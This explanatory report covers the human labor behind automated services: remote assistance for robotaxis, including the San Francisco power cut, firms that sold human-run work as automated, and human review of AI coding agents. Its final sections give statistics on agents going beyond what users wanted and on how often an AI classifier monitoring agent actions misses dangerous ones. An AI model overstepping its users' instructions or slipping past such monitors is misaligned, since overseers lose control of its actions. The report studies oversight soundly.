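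Call centers also have to prepare for bursts of requests, and they often use a formula called Erlang C to calculate how many people they need. It gives the chance that a request will have to wait. The formula assumes that requests arrive at random around a steady average rate, that each takes a random amount of time, and that any free agent can take the next one.

The calculation starts with the workload, A, which is the number of requests per hour multiplied by the hours each one takes. If 600 requests an hour take an average of 30 seconds each, A is 5, meaning that they would keep five agents busy all the time. With N agents on duty:

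X = (A^N ÷ N!) × N ÷ (N − A)

chance of waiting = X ÷ (X + the sum of A^k ÷ k! for every k from 0 to N − 1)

average wait = chance of waiting × average handling time ÷ (N − A)

The table applies the formula to a small company and to a large one with ten times as many requests. The request rates and the 30-second handling time are invented for the example.

| Company | Requests per hour | Agents on duty | Time agents are busy | Requests that wait | Average wait |
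|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 600 | 7 | 71% | 32% | 4.9 seconds |
| Large, same requests per agent | 6,000 | 70 | 71% | 0.5% | under 0.01 seconds |
| Large, fewer agents | 6,000 | 56 | 89% | 31% | 1.5 seconds |

Almost a third of the small company's requests have to wait, compared with one in 200 at the large company, even though both get the same number of requests per agent. Random bursts partly cancel out in a large pool because when one group of cars is sending more requests than usual, another is probably sending fewer, and the same agents can serve both.

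The large company could therefore handle ten times as many requests with eight times as many agents and keep a similar share of cars waiting. The small company needs two spare agents for a workload of five, or 40 percent, while the large company needs six for a workload of 50, or 12 percent. With 14 fewer seats than proportional staffing would require, the large company would need about 70 fewer employees.

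Cutting from 70 agents to 56 may be unwise. The formula assumes that people work equally well however busy they are, but 56 agents would be busy 89 percent of the time, well above the 70 percent limit that Cummings and Mitchell cite. A company that cares about the quality of the answers might keep all 70 agents and accept some idle time.

Pooling also requires agents who can replace one another. Waymo certifies its agents for specific kinds of requests, so its 70 agents form several smaller, overlapping pools. Emergencies go only to the senior team in the United States, and that team can be overloaded while other agents are free.

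The formula does not apply when the workload exceeds the number of agents. If the large company's requests doubled to 12,000 an hour, 70 agents could answer only 8,400. The queue would grow by 60 cars a minute, and after ten minutes a new request would take more than four minutes to reach an agent. In practice the queue would stop growing once every car was in it, since a waiting car doesn't send new requests.

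Random variation alone would almost never double the rate for that long in a large fleet. Only an event that affects many cars at once would do so, and pooling then offers little protection because many cars need help at the same time. According to its letter, Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are, and when they have too much to do it can call in more people, move work to another center or take some robotaxis out of service.

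### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day and that the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests. The backlog delayed the agents' answers and left some cars stopped on already crowded streets.

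Waymo (2026) gave a more detailed account to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi rides. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles spent some time in the affected area. The first traffic lights failed around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above the usual level, and at about 5:55 Waymo suspended its service. During the day its cars made 1,593 stops that lasted two minutes or more and met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. After more than 96 percent of those stops, the car drove on by itself. Workers or first responders had to retrieve the car in the remaining cases.

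Waymo cautioned that some of these stops had ordinary causes, such as traffic jams. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, describes "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" as stalled, but that is the number of long stops. Only 829 robotaxis were in the area, so each made an average of almost two.

Waymo's agents may have been able to handle the total amount of work. If every one of the 7,000 crossings had required a 30-second check, the checks would have taken 58 hours, which 70 agents could have completed in 50 minutes. This estimate is rough, because 70 is the number on duty two months later and a check may take much longer in gridlock. But it suggests that the problem was largely that too many requests arrived in the same hour, while agents also had to serve other cities on a Saturday evening.

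Waymo's cars normally resolve most of their questions without an agent's answer, which keeps the queue short when agents are busy. According to Waymo, however, the cars waited for an agent to respond at dark traffic lights. This made the queue longer, because cars that would usually have left it stayed.

Stanford CIS, a law and technology center, noted that stopped robotaxis were also blocking one another, so someone might have had to free them in a particular order. A system that handles each car's request separately has no obvious way to do this. An agent could approve one car's path through an intersection and find it still blocked by the car in front.

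City employees did some of the work that Waymo's staff couldn't get to. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others blocked fire crews and public transit. The city documented at least four cases in which first responders moved a car, while Waymo knew of two. Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's emergency management department, told a hearing that responders had become "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles," according to The Voice of San Francisco. Neither the on-duty ratio nor the payroll ratio includes this labor, because the city pays for it.

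Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the event an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, according to Fortune (2025). The timing supports that view, since Waymo had about five hours between the first outages and the surge in requests, then took nearly another hour to suspend the service. The queue would have been shorter if fewer cars had been in the area at five o'clock.

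Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, so that staff can respond sooner. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars the reason the lights are off and reduces their requests. At a March 2026 hearing, Waymo's representatives declined to disclose the ratio of remote operators to vehicles or say when the company would have more capacity to respond, according to SFCTA.

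The second change saves labor by dropping a human check. Waymo said it had introduced these confirmations as a precaution in its early days and was now adapting them to a larger fleet. The check added little safety and a good deal of delay if agents almost always approved the crossing, but dropping it removes some protection if they sometimes stopped a car from making a mistake. Markey asked how often an agent's input changes the car's plan, which would help settle this, but Waymo withheld the answer.

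### Ratios and rules

Regulators can limit the number of cars per person directly, require quick responses, or specify what the remote person must be able to do.

In December 2023, China's transport ministry issued national guidelines that allow fully driverless taxis to operate with remote safety operators if the city government agrees. The guidelines call for at least one operator for every three vehicles. At that ratio, Waymo would need 1,000 people on duty at any time to keep 3,000 vehicles in service around the clock, and about 5,000 on the payroll, or 1.7 per vehicle.

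Chinese companies have reported much higher ratios of cars to remote assistants. Pony.ai told investors in 2025 that one assistant could handle about 20 of its cars and that it aimed for 30 by the end of the year. The company may have been describing a different job from the one in the guidelines, or local authorities may have allowed a higher ratio.

| Operator or rule | Date | Vehicles per remote worker on duty | Vehicles included |
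|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese national guidelines | December 2023 | at most 3 | driverless taxis with remote safety operators |
| Cruise | November 2023 | 15 to 20 | driverless cars in operation |
| Pony.ai | 2025 | about 20, with a goal of 30 | not specified |
| Waymo | February 2026 | 43 | whole fleet |
| Waymo, estimate | February 2026 | 17 to 23 | cars moving at a typical moment |

When only moving cars are counted, Waymo's ratio is about the same as Cruise's in 2023, so the apparent doubling from about 20 to 43 could come entirely from the choice of which vehicles to count. The similar ratios don't show that Waymo's cars need as much help as Cruise's did, because agents at the two companies may do different jobs and Waymo may keep more people in reserve.

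A fixed limit on the number of cars per remote assistant is easy to check and guarantees spare staff in an emergency. But it doesn't let a company use fewer assistants per car when its cars need less help, and the assistants may have so little to do that they stop paying attention.

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires every driverless vehicle to have a "technical supervisor", a person who can remotely switch off the automated system and approve maneuvers that the vehicle proposes. The law doesn't require the supervisor to watch the vehicle continuously, and it doesn't limit how many vehicles one person can supervise. A 2022 ordinance sets out support work more explicitly than most American rules do. Its requirements include an inspection before the first trip of each day and a more thorough one every 90 days.

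California sets training requirements for remote staff but does not appear to set a ratio of staff to cars. In early 2026 the Public Utilities Commission asked companies whether it should set a maximum time for customer support staff to reach a passenger. Waymo opposed this, arguing that staffing and response times change as fleets grow and the cars learn to handle more situations. That argument would be stronger against a fixed ratio, because a limit on response time lets a company reduce its staff as its cars improve, provided that people still get an answer in time.

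San Francisco asked the state to have companies write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets, consult the city about them and rehearse them with city agencies. This would address the weakness in the queueing calculation, since a year's average response time can be excellent even if one evening was disastrous. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the 2008 study of waiting times and now directs a center at George Mason University, also saw the power cut as evidence that regulators should set rules for remote assistance.

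### The fleet in late 2026

Waymo had 4,488 vehicles by the end of November 2026, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo does not appear to have published an updated number of agents. Keeping February's ratio of vehicles to agents would take about 105 agents on duty. If Waymo still had 70 on duty, each would be responsible for about 64 vehicles.

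Waymo plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, according to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. At February's ratio of agents to vehicles, that fleet would need about 470 agents on duty and more than 2,300 employed. To manage with the original 70 on duty, Waymo would have to cut answered requests per car by about 85 percent, not counting any efficiency gained from the larger pool.

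Empty driving also affects the labor needed for each ride. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo provided a record 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, but that nearly half of its miles there were driven without a passenger. Cars can get stuck on the way to a pickup or a depot, so agents may spend a good part of their time helping cars with nobody inside.

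According to *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026), Tesla's Austin fleet appeared to be running without human supervisors in the cars by August 2026. If so, the software and remote staff now do the work that one person per car used to do. Tesla hasn't disclosed how many remote operators it has.

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after several had driven into construction zones, and Waymo then withdrew from freeways nationwide (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Rivers counts 11 incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 9, none of which caused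 a collision or an injury.

More remote assistants would not necessarily have prevented these incidents, because they can help only when a car requests it. A car that drives past a row of cones without stopping may never send a request. Someone watching each car continuously might have noticed, but that would have required hundreds more people on duty. Waymo instead kept its cars off the roads where the problem occurred while it worked on the software.

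## Services sold as automated that people were running

Robotaxi companies acknowledge that people help their cars but refuse to disclose how often. Some other companies have sold services as automated while people did most or all of the work. Customers usually can't tell, because the order arrives or the receipt appears either way. The workers may be doing the task, correcting the machine, or labeling past cases to train it.

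| What people do | What happens if they all stop working | What should happen to the work as the software improves |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task | The service stops | It grows with sales until software can take over |
| Correct or approve the machine's output | Difficult cases wait, or mistakes reach customers | It falls per task |
| Label past cases for training | Customers notice nothing at first, but the software improves more slowly | It falls per task, then rises when products or locations change |

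Most of the evidence is about companies that a regulator, prosecutor or reporter investigated. It shows how much a company's claims about automation can differ from its actual staffing, but it doesn't give the average difference across automated services.

### Shopping and drive-through orders

Nate was a shopping app that promised to buy things from any online store with one tap, using AI to choose the size, enter the payment and shipping details and confirm the purchase. In February 2020 an investor asked the founder, Albert Saniger, how often a human had to get involved. He replied that the automation succeeded 93 to 97 percent of the time, according to a civil complaint that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2025) filed against him. The SEC alleges that people were completing virtually all orders by hand at the time. In June 2021 an employee messaged Saniger that the automation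 rate was "essentially zero."

Federal prosecutors, who brought a parallel criminal case, allege that hundreds of contractors at a call center in the Philippines placed the orders. Saniger restricted access to the dashboard that showed the automation rate and called the data a "trade secret," according to *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. The SEC says he also kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors whose orders workers were to complete promptly. An investor who tested the app would therefore have seen a successful purchase without learning how it was made.

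According to the indictment, as quoted by PhilSTAR Life, a natural disaster in the Philippines created a backlog of purchases in October 2021, and Saniger had an employee set up a second call center in Romania. Around the same time, Nate began using bots, simpler programs that can buy only from websites they have been set up for. The SEC says these bots completed a significant portion of orders. The share of orders completed by people therefore fell, but Saniger had told investors that Nate was better than a bot.

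The Information, a technology news site, cast doubt on Nate's use of AI in June 2022. Nate then failed to raise more money and closed in January 2023. After the article, Saniger said that people handled only payment risk, data labeling, training and "edge cases," according to *The First Real Test* (2026), an analysis of the case by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The government alleges that workers were doing the task itself. Saniger has pleaded not guilty, and as of June 2026 the criminal case was heading toward trial.

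The record on Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for drive-through restaurants, is firmer because the SEC made formal findings, which Presto neither admitted nor denied when it settled. Between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto claimed in five filings that the system eliminated "human order taking." According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), the first version of Presto's own technology turned the customer's speech into text and displayed it to a worker, usually in the Philippines or India. The worker had to enter every order, and software then read a confirmation back to the customer.

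Presto also reported that more than 95 percent of orders needed no intervention, but it counted only interventions by restaurant staff, not those by its own remote workers. Even by that definition, the figure was too high for most locations. In December 2023 Presto disclosed an average of 85 percent across the restaurants using its own technology, so restaurant employees had to step in on about 15 percent of orders, in addition to the remote worker who entered each one.

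Restaurants could still benefit, since their own staff took far fewer orders. Total labor may have fallen too, because one pool of remote workers can serve several restaurants, as Waymo's agents do with cars. But Presto had told investors that the labor was gone when much of it had moved to workers employed by Presto or its contractors.

Some Presto executives saw the problem early. In January 2023 one objected that the company was advertising its accuracy without disclosing that the AI was "doing NONE of the work." Presto corrected its claims only after it learned of the SEC's investigation. It acknowledged using remote workers in October 2023 and reported in November that over 70 percent of orders needed them. In December it explained that this figure came from a few restaurants testing a newer version, and that people handled every order at most of the others. The SEC imposed no fine,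 according to its summary of the order, and considered Presto's cooperation and poor finances in accepting the settlement.

### A home robot with a remote operator

1X sells NEO, a humanoid robot for household chores, for $20,000 or $499 a month. According to 1X's *NEO* product page, the robot "works autonomously by default," and owners can schedule a company employee to guide it remotely through chores it hasn't learned. When Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tested NEO in October 2025, a person operated it remotely for every task, according to DroneXL (2025) and TBPN Digest (2025).

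1X did not conceal this. According to The Shortcut's *Neo 1X is a humanoid robot that’ll try to do the housework*, its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told Stern that 1X aimed for NEO to do "most of the things in your home autonomously" in 2026. The company has also announced an update that it says lets NEO perform tasks with objects it has never encountered. The 100 percent figure describes one demonstration of an early robot, so it doesn't show how much help NEO needs now. 1X does not appear to have published the share of chores that its employees do.

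Remote operation would be expensive to sustain because, like remote driving, it takes one person per machine. If an operator costs $20 an hour, a $499 monthly subscription pays for about 25 hours, or less than an hour a day, with nothing left for the robot. 1X therefore has a strong financial reason to make NEO more autonomous. If it didn't succeed, owners might notice because they would have to keep scheduling operators.

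Delivery robots need much less of each operator's time. Serve Robotics had over 2,000 of them on sidewalks at the end of 2025. Remote supervisors monitor the fleet by video and help at some street crossings or when a robot is stuck. If a robot breaks down or runs out of power, an employee retrieves or repairs it. The company's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to investors, describes this work openly but omits how often the robots need help and how many each supervisor watches.

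### What Amazon's reviewers did

Amazon's Just Walk Out system uses cameras and sensors to record what shoppers take from the shelves and charges them after they leave. In May 2023, The Information reported that, as of mid-2022, more than 1,000 people in India were labeling video to train the system and double-checking some transactions. People performed about 700 reviews for every 1,000 sales, compared with a target of 20 to 50, according to *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of that reporting.

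The story spread widely in April 2024, when Amazon removed the system from its large American grocery stores. By then, many people online believed that workers in India watched shoppers live and added up their bills. Amazon (2024) called such reports "erroneous" and said its staff label data and "don't watch live video of shoppers to generate receipts."

That denial does not contradict the original report, which was about labeling and checking. According to The Information's *What's Behind Headlines About Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' Feature*, Amazon disputed the number of workers but acknowledged that they labeled footage and validated some transactions.

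Dilip Kumar, one of the system's inventors, gave a fuller explanation to Del Rey (2024), in *Amazon’s co-inventor of ‘Just Walk Out’ tech*. He said staff labeled past shopping trips for training, audited a small sample of videos for accuracy, and reviewed some trips when the software's confidence was low. The low-confidence reviews could happen before the customer got a receipt, he said, but the "vast majority" of receipts were automatic. He declined to disclose the percentage.

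Asked about the 700 reviews, Kumar said the number "sounds high" and was probably a combination of different kinds of work. He confirmed that Amazon had labeled a significant portion of the early transactions in its large stores, but said it had done so after customers got their receipts. The stores were running largely on their own if most of the 700 reviews were part of this large training project, but if most took place before billing, Amazon had in effect moved many cashier jobs to India. The published number combines both kinds of work, so even if it is accurate, 70 percent is only an upper limit on the share of sales that people checked before Amazon charged the customer.

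### Which work should shrink

Correction work should shrink the most steadily, because better software makes fewer mistakes and produces fewer uncertain results. Presto's newer version provides some evidence, since people entered about 70 percent of its orders in the second half of 2023, down from all orders in the first version. But only a few restaurants used the newer version, and if Presto chose ones with simple menus or little background noise, the improvement would look larger than it was.

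The number of corrections also depends on how readily people step in. According to Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes*, Presto's later chief executive, Lefevre, argued that its workers intervened too often, which made the software look less capable and gave it fewer difficult cases to learn from. If he was right, Presto could have saved labor without changing the software. But a company can also lower its correction rate by letting more wrong orders through, so a falling rate is an improvement only if the error rate doesn't rise.

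Software also tends to take over the easy cases first. If the share of orders that need a person falls from 70 percent to 35 percent, but those orders take twice as much human time on average, the labor per order stays the same. This would be visible in human minutes per completed task but not in the percentage of tasks that need a person.

Some checking should continue however good the software becomes. Kumar pointed out that a system can't audit its own output, which is why Amazon has people examine a sample. The sample size needed hardly depends on total sales. To estimate an error rate of about 1 percent to within 0.2 percentage points, a company needs to check roughly 9,500 randomly chosen sales, whether it makes one million or 100 million. The cost of auditing per sale therefore falls as the business grows, because the auditors' workload stays the same.

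A system needs the most human labeling when it is new, but later changes can increase the need again. An Amazon spokesman told Del Rey that planned changes to the layout and products of the company's grocery stores would have required significant retraining of Just Walk Out. A company that keeps entering new places may therefore employ as many labelers as before, even if it needs fewer per sale.

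Kumar told GeekWire that human involvement in Just Walk Out "progressively has gone down" and that only this decline allowed Amazon to open so many stores at once. His claim is plausible, since Amazon planned to more than double the roughly 140 outside locations using the system in 2024. But without figures for the hours of human work per sale in two different years, outsiders cannot tell how large the decline was or which kind of work it affected.

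### Why companies withhold the number

Investors pay more for a company whose costs don't rise with every sale. Saniger raised over $42 million for Nate, and prosecutors allege that investors gave it partly because of his claims about AI. If he had disclosed that contractors placed the orders, Nate would have looked like a business that depended on call-center labor. Presto was trying to present itself as an AI company while it still earned most of its revenue from its older business, tablets for paying at restaurant tables.

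Customers may also object to strangers watching them through a machine's cameras. 1X could hardly avoid telling buyers about its remote operators, since they see inside buyers' homes through NEO's cameras. Shops and restaurants have less need to tell customers about their remote workers.

Honest companies may also worry, as May Mobility did, that readers will misinterpret accurate numbers. The Information complained that its Amazon story had become distorted as it spread. A company whose staff label 70 percent of its sales once, to train a new system, could look worse than a competitor whose staff permanently correct 30 percent. This risk is a reason to publish more detail rather than withhold the number, since withholding it also protects companies with something to hide.

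### What comparable disclosure would include

A useful disclosure would start with the share of tasks completed without action by anyone, including contractors and remote staff. By that measure, the "non-intervention" rate for Presto's first version would have been zero instead of more than 95 percent.

It would also give the human minutes per task, with separate figures for doing, correcting and labeling, and the error rate that customers experienced. All of these figures should cover the same period and, ideally, every location, with any omitted locations named. Presto's 70 percent figure was misleading even after the company began correcting its claims, because readers couldn't tell that it came from a handful of test sites.

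An outside auditor would have to check the work records, since a demonstration can be staged and, in Nate's case, allegedly was. Even a label on a demonstration would help. *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), from Token Runner, a little-known website about AI, examined ten videos by humanoid robot makers in October 2026. For three, the video or its accompanying page stated that the robot was acting autonomously. One was partly labeled, five didn't specify, and the site could not check the last one.

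American securities law requires much less than this. The cases against Presto and Saniger concern false or misleading statements to investors, and neither established a general duty to publish how much work people do. Quinn Emanuel sensibly advises companies to take particular care with "concrete, verifiable metrics," but a cautious company could follow that advice by publishing no automation rate and calling its product autonomous.

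## Reviewing the work of software agents

Presto and Amazon hired the people who corrected or checked their software. With an AI agent, the customer's own employees usually do that work. An agent is an AI system with tools that let it run code, edit files, send messages or take other actions. Most measurements of how people oversee agents come from programmers, who adopted agents first. Users of Claude Code, a widely used agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to its maker, the AI company Anthropic.

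### What each form of oversight costs

A programmer can approve each action before the agent takes it, watch the agent and interrupt, answer its questions, review the finished work, or review only a sample of it. The table shows the estimated human time each method takes for one agent working for one hour, based on assumptions invented for the example.

| Form of oversight | Assumption | Human minutes per agent-hour |
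|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | 40 requests, 15 seconds each | 10 |
| Watching and interrupting | one person follows all the work | 60 |
| Answering questions | three questions, two minutes each | 6 |
| Reviewing finished work | one change, 12 minutes | 12 |
| Reviewing a sample | one change in four, 12 minutes each | 3 |

Approval disrupts work more than the ten minutes suggest, because the agent stops until someone answers and the person can't concentrate on anything else for long. Answering an agent's questions takes less of a person's time, but it has the same weakness as remote assistance for robotaxis, since an agent that doesn't notice a problem won't ask about it.

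Reviewing finished work cannot prevent an irreversible action, such as sending an email to a customer. Such actions seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8 percent of agent actions taken through the company's public API were irreversible. Claude classified the actions, and it could not always tell real ones from simulated ones.

### How users approve and interrupt

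Claude Code originally asked its users to approve each command or file change, unless they told it to stop asking. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in roughly 20 percent of their sessions. Among people with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions behind them. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic plausibly interprets the difference as a shift from checking every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. But the interruption rate overstates how often people caught a mistake, because only 32 percent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17 percent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in some others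 the user wanted to do the next step themselves.

Claude Code also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does this more often than people interrupt it. It offered a choice between approaches in 35 percent of the stops that Anthropic classified, and asked for approval or confirmation in 11 percent. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If each intervention took the same amount of time, the labor spent on interventions fell by 39 percent per session.

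Users approve nearly all of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic's undated engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* puts the acceptance rate at 93 percent. By August 2026 it was 97 percent, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading the requests, because if one requested action in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9 percent. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, which replaced one permission request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

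The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so developers might be more careful with a real company's database. Anthropic also used the result to justify replacing human approval with software. Still, repetition probably explains why refusals fell so much as the session went on, since low stakes alone don't account for the drop.

Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents before starting a task, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must reflect users' preferences rather than errors in the plans. But one decision on a plan covers many actions, which gives people a reason to read it. A company that wants more oversight in the same amount of time could ask its staff to make fewer, larger decisions.

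Many users of Claude Code had stopped approving each command individually. By June 2026, about half of the active users of its command-line version had written standing rules that approved some commands in advance, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

### Review when AI writes most of the code

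At most software companies, a programmer submits a change as a pull request, and a colleague reads it before it goes into the shared code. Because AI speeds up coding, this review can become the bottleneck.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied one mid-sized company, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 AI was writing about 90 percent of them, and output per active developer had slightly more than doubled.

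| Measure | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, early 2025 = 100 | 100 | 310 |
| People reviewing, early 2025 = 100 | 100 | 150 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a human-written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

People reviewed more pull requests, although the share they reviewed fell. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026, and the number that received a written comment rose from 39 to about 65. The number of reviewers grew by half, so each commented on about as many pull requests as before. The median reviewer still commented on around three a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading that found nothing wrong. But the number of pull requests with no human review rose about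 ninefold, from 11 to 99 on the same scale.

The typical change also grew from 35 lines to 61. After the goal was announced, changes written by AI took about 20 percent longer from first human review to merging than the same developers' other changes, after adjusting for size. This is elapsed time, which may be mostly waiting, so it doesn't show that reviewers worked 20 percent longer. The delay would have been longer if the company had not started letting software approve some changes. According to He and colleagues, the company kept up by bypassing human reviewers, not by reviewing faster.

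Defects did not visibly increase. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. The number of reversals per developer rose, but more slowly than output. Many changes may never have needed a human reader, or the damage may take longer to appear, since these measures don't capture security holes, outages, or code that nobody understands well enough to repair. The company was also unusually favorable to AI, with no limits on what its developers spent on the tools.

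Other studies differ on whether AI-written code takes more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-written code. He et al. found no difference in the number of rounds but about 9 percent more human comments.

In public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, agents' pull requests merge faster than people's. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) finds this in every month it covers. It also finds that agents' changes are less likely to get any review, although that gap is narrowing. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also finds faster merging but describes the difference as negligible.

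The mix of tasks probably explains part of the contradiction. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) examines 33,707 pull requests by agents and finds that 28.3 percent merged instantly, which leaves no time for a person to read them closely. Agents often abandoned other pull requests when a reviewer asked for subjective improvements. The median merge time can therefore be very short even when a minority of changes take up most of the reviewers' effort.

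### One engineer and ten agents

Suppose an engineer runs ten agents, each of which produces one change an hour that takes 12 minutes to review. Reviewing everything would take 120 minutes of labor per hour, so an engineer who did nothing else would finish five changes an hour and leave five waiting. At the end of an eight-hour day, 40 changes would be waiting, which is another full day of review.

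The engineer's fan-out is therefore five agents, or three to four if the engineer is busy no more than 70 percent of the time, the limit that Cummings and Mitchell cite. Kai, an engineer profiled in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when necessary. Kai still reads every code review that the agent writes for other teams.

To keep ten agents running, the engineer needs a second reviewer or a way to read less. The next table compares some options over ten hours, in which the agents produce 100 changes. It assumes that ten of these changes contain a serious defect and that a careful reviewer catches 70% of defects.

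| Policy | Review minutes per hour | Serious defects found | Serious defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 120 | 7 | 3 |
| Review a random fifth | 24 | 1.4 | 8.6 |
| Review the riskiest fifth | 24 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| Combine changes in pairs and review them all | 90 | 6 | 4 |

Random sampling saves 80 percent of the labor but misses most of the defects. It is more useful for estimating how many defects there are, as in Amazon's audits of its checkout system.

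The row for risk-based review assumes that 69 percent of the defects are in the fifth of changes that software flags for review. That percentage comes from *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, but the paper's model used simple clues, such as the size of the change and the types of files in it, to predict which changes would take the most effort to review, not which ones had defects. A one-line change to a password check can be easy to review and still contain a serious defect.

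If the prediction worked that well for defects, reviewing the first fifth of the changes would take 50 minutes per defect found, and reviewing the other four-fifths would take more than seven hours per defect. Whether to read that second group depends on how much harm a missed defect could do. Seven hours is reasonable for code that controls a medical device but a lot for code that draws an internal chart. The engineer should also read a few of the low-risk changes at random, because otherwise nobody would learn that the model was overlooking a type of defect. Reading one in 20 would add about five minutes an hour.

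Larger changes save review time only if the reviewer can reuse some of the background knowledge. The table assumes that a double-sized change takes 18 minutes to review, rather than the 24 it would take if review time doubled with size, and that the reviewer catches six defects in ten because the change is harder to follow.

Companies can also ask authors to check their code changes before a colleague sees them. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that developers at a large multinational company found such early checks among the most helpful measures, along with better conditions for reviewing, such as writing down unwritten knowledge for the AI tools. If a person does the early check, part of the labor only moves from the reviewer to the author. A tool removes that labor only if it checks the change well enough that nobody has to repeat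 the check.

### Screening by a second AI

A second AI can examine every action and pass only the suspicious ones to a person. The labor this saves depends on how often the second AI flags harmless actions, which vastly outnumber dangerous ones.

Claude Code's "auto mode" lets the agent read files and edit files within the project without a check, since these actions either change nothing or are easy to undo. An AI classifier decides whether to allow or block most other actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. A fast filter first gives a yes-or-no answer and leans toward blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model reasons through it before making a final decision.

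Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The fast filter alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of them, and adding the second stage reduced that to 0.4 percent, or about 40 actions. But the second stage also let through more of the dangerous actions. On a separate set of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the miss rate rose from 6.6 percent with the filter alone to 17 percent with both stages. With so few cases, the true rate for both stages could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent.

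The share of alarms that are real depends on three numbers. Let b be the share of actions that are dangerous, m the share of dangerous actions the screen misses, and f the share of harmless actions it flags:

share of alarms that are real = b(1 − m) ÷ [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

The table applies Anthropic's error rates to 100,000 actions. It assumes that a person spends two minutes on each alarm.

| Dangerous actions | Screen | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Hours of human work |
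|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | fast filter only | 93 | 8,492 | 1.1% | 286 |
| 1 in 1,000 | both stages | 83 | 400 | 17% | 16 |
| 1 in 10,000 | fast filter only | 9 | 8,499 | 0.1% | 284 |
| 1 in 10,000 | both stages | 8 | 400 | 2% | 14 |

Reviewing all 100,000 actions at two minutes each would take more than 3,300 hours, so even the crude filter saves over 90 percent of the labor. The second stage removes most of the remaining labor, but in the first case it misses ten more dangers out of 100.

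A safer agent hardly reduces the reviewer's workload. If dangerous actions become ten times rarer, the reviewer still gets about 400 false alarms, and only one alarm in 50 is real. A reviewer who has dismissed 49 harmless alarms in a row may dismiss the next one too, which would bring back the problem with permission requests.

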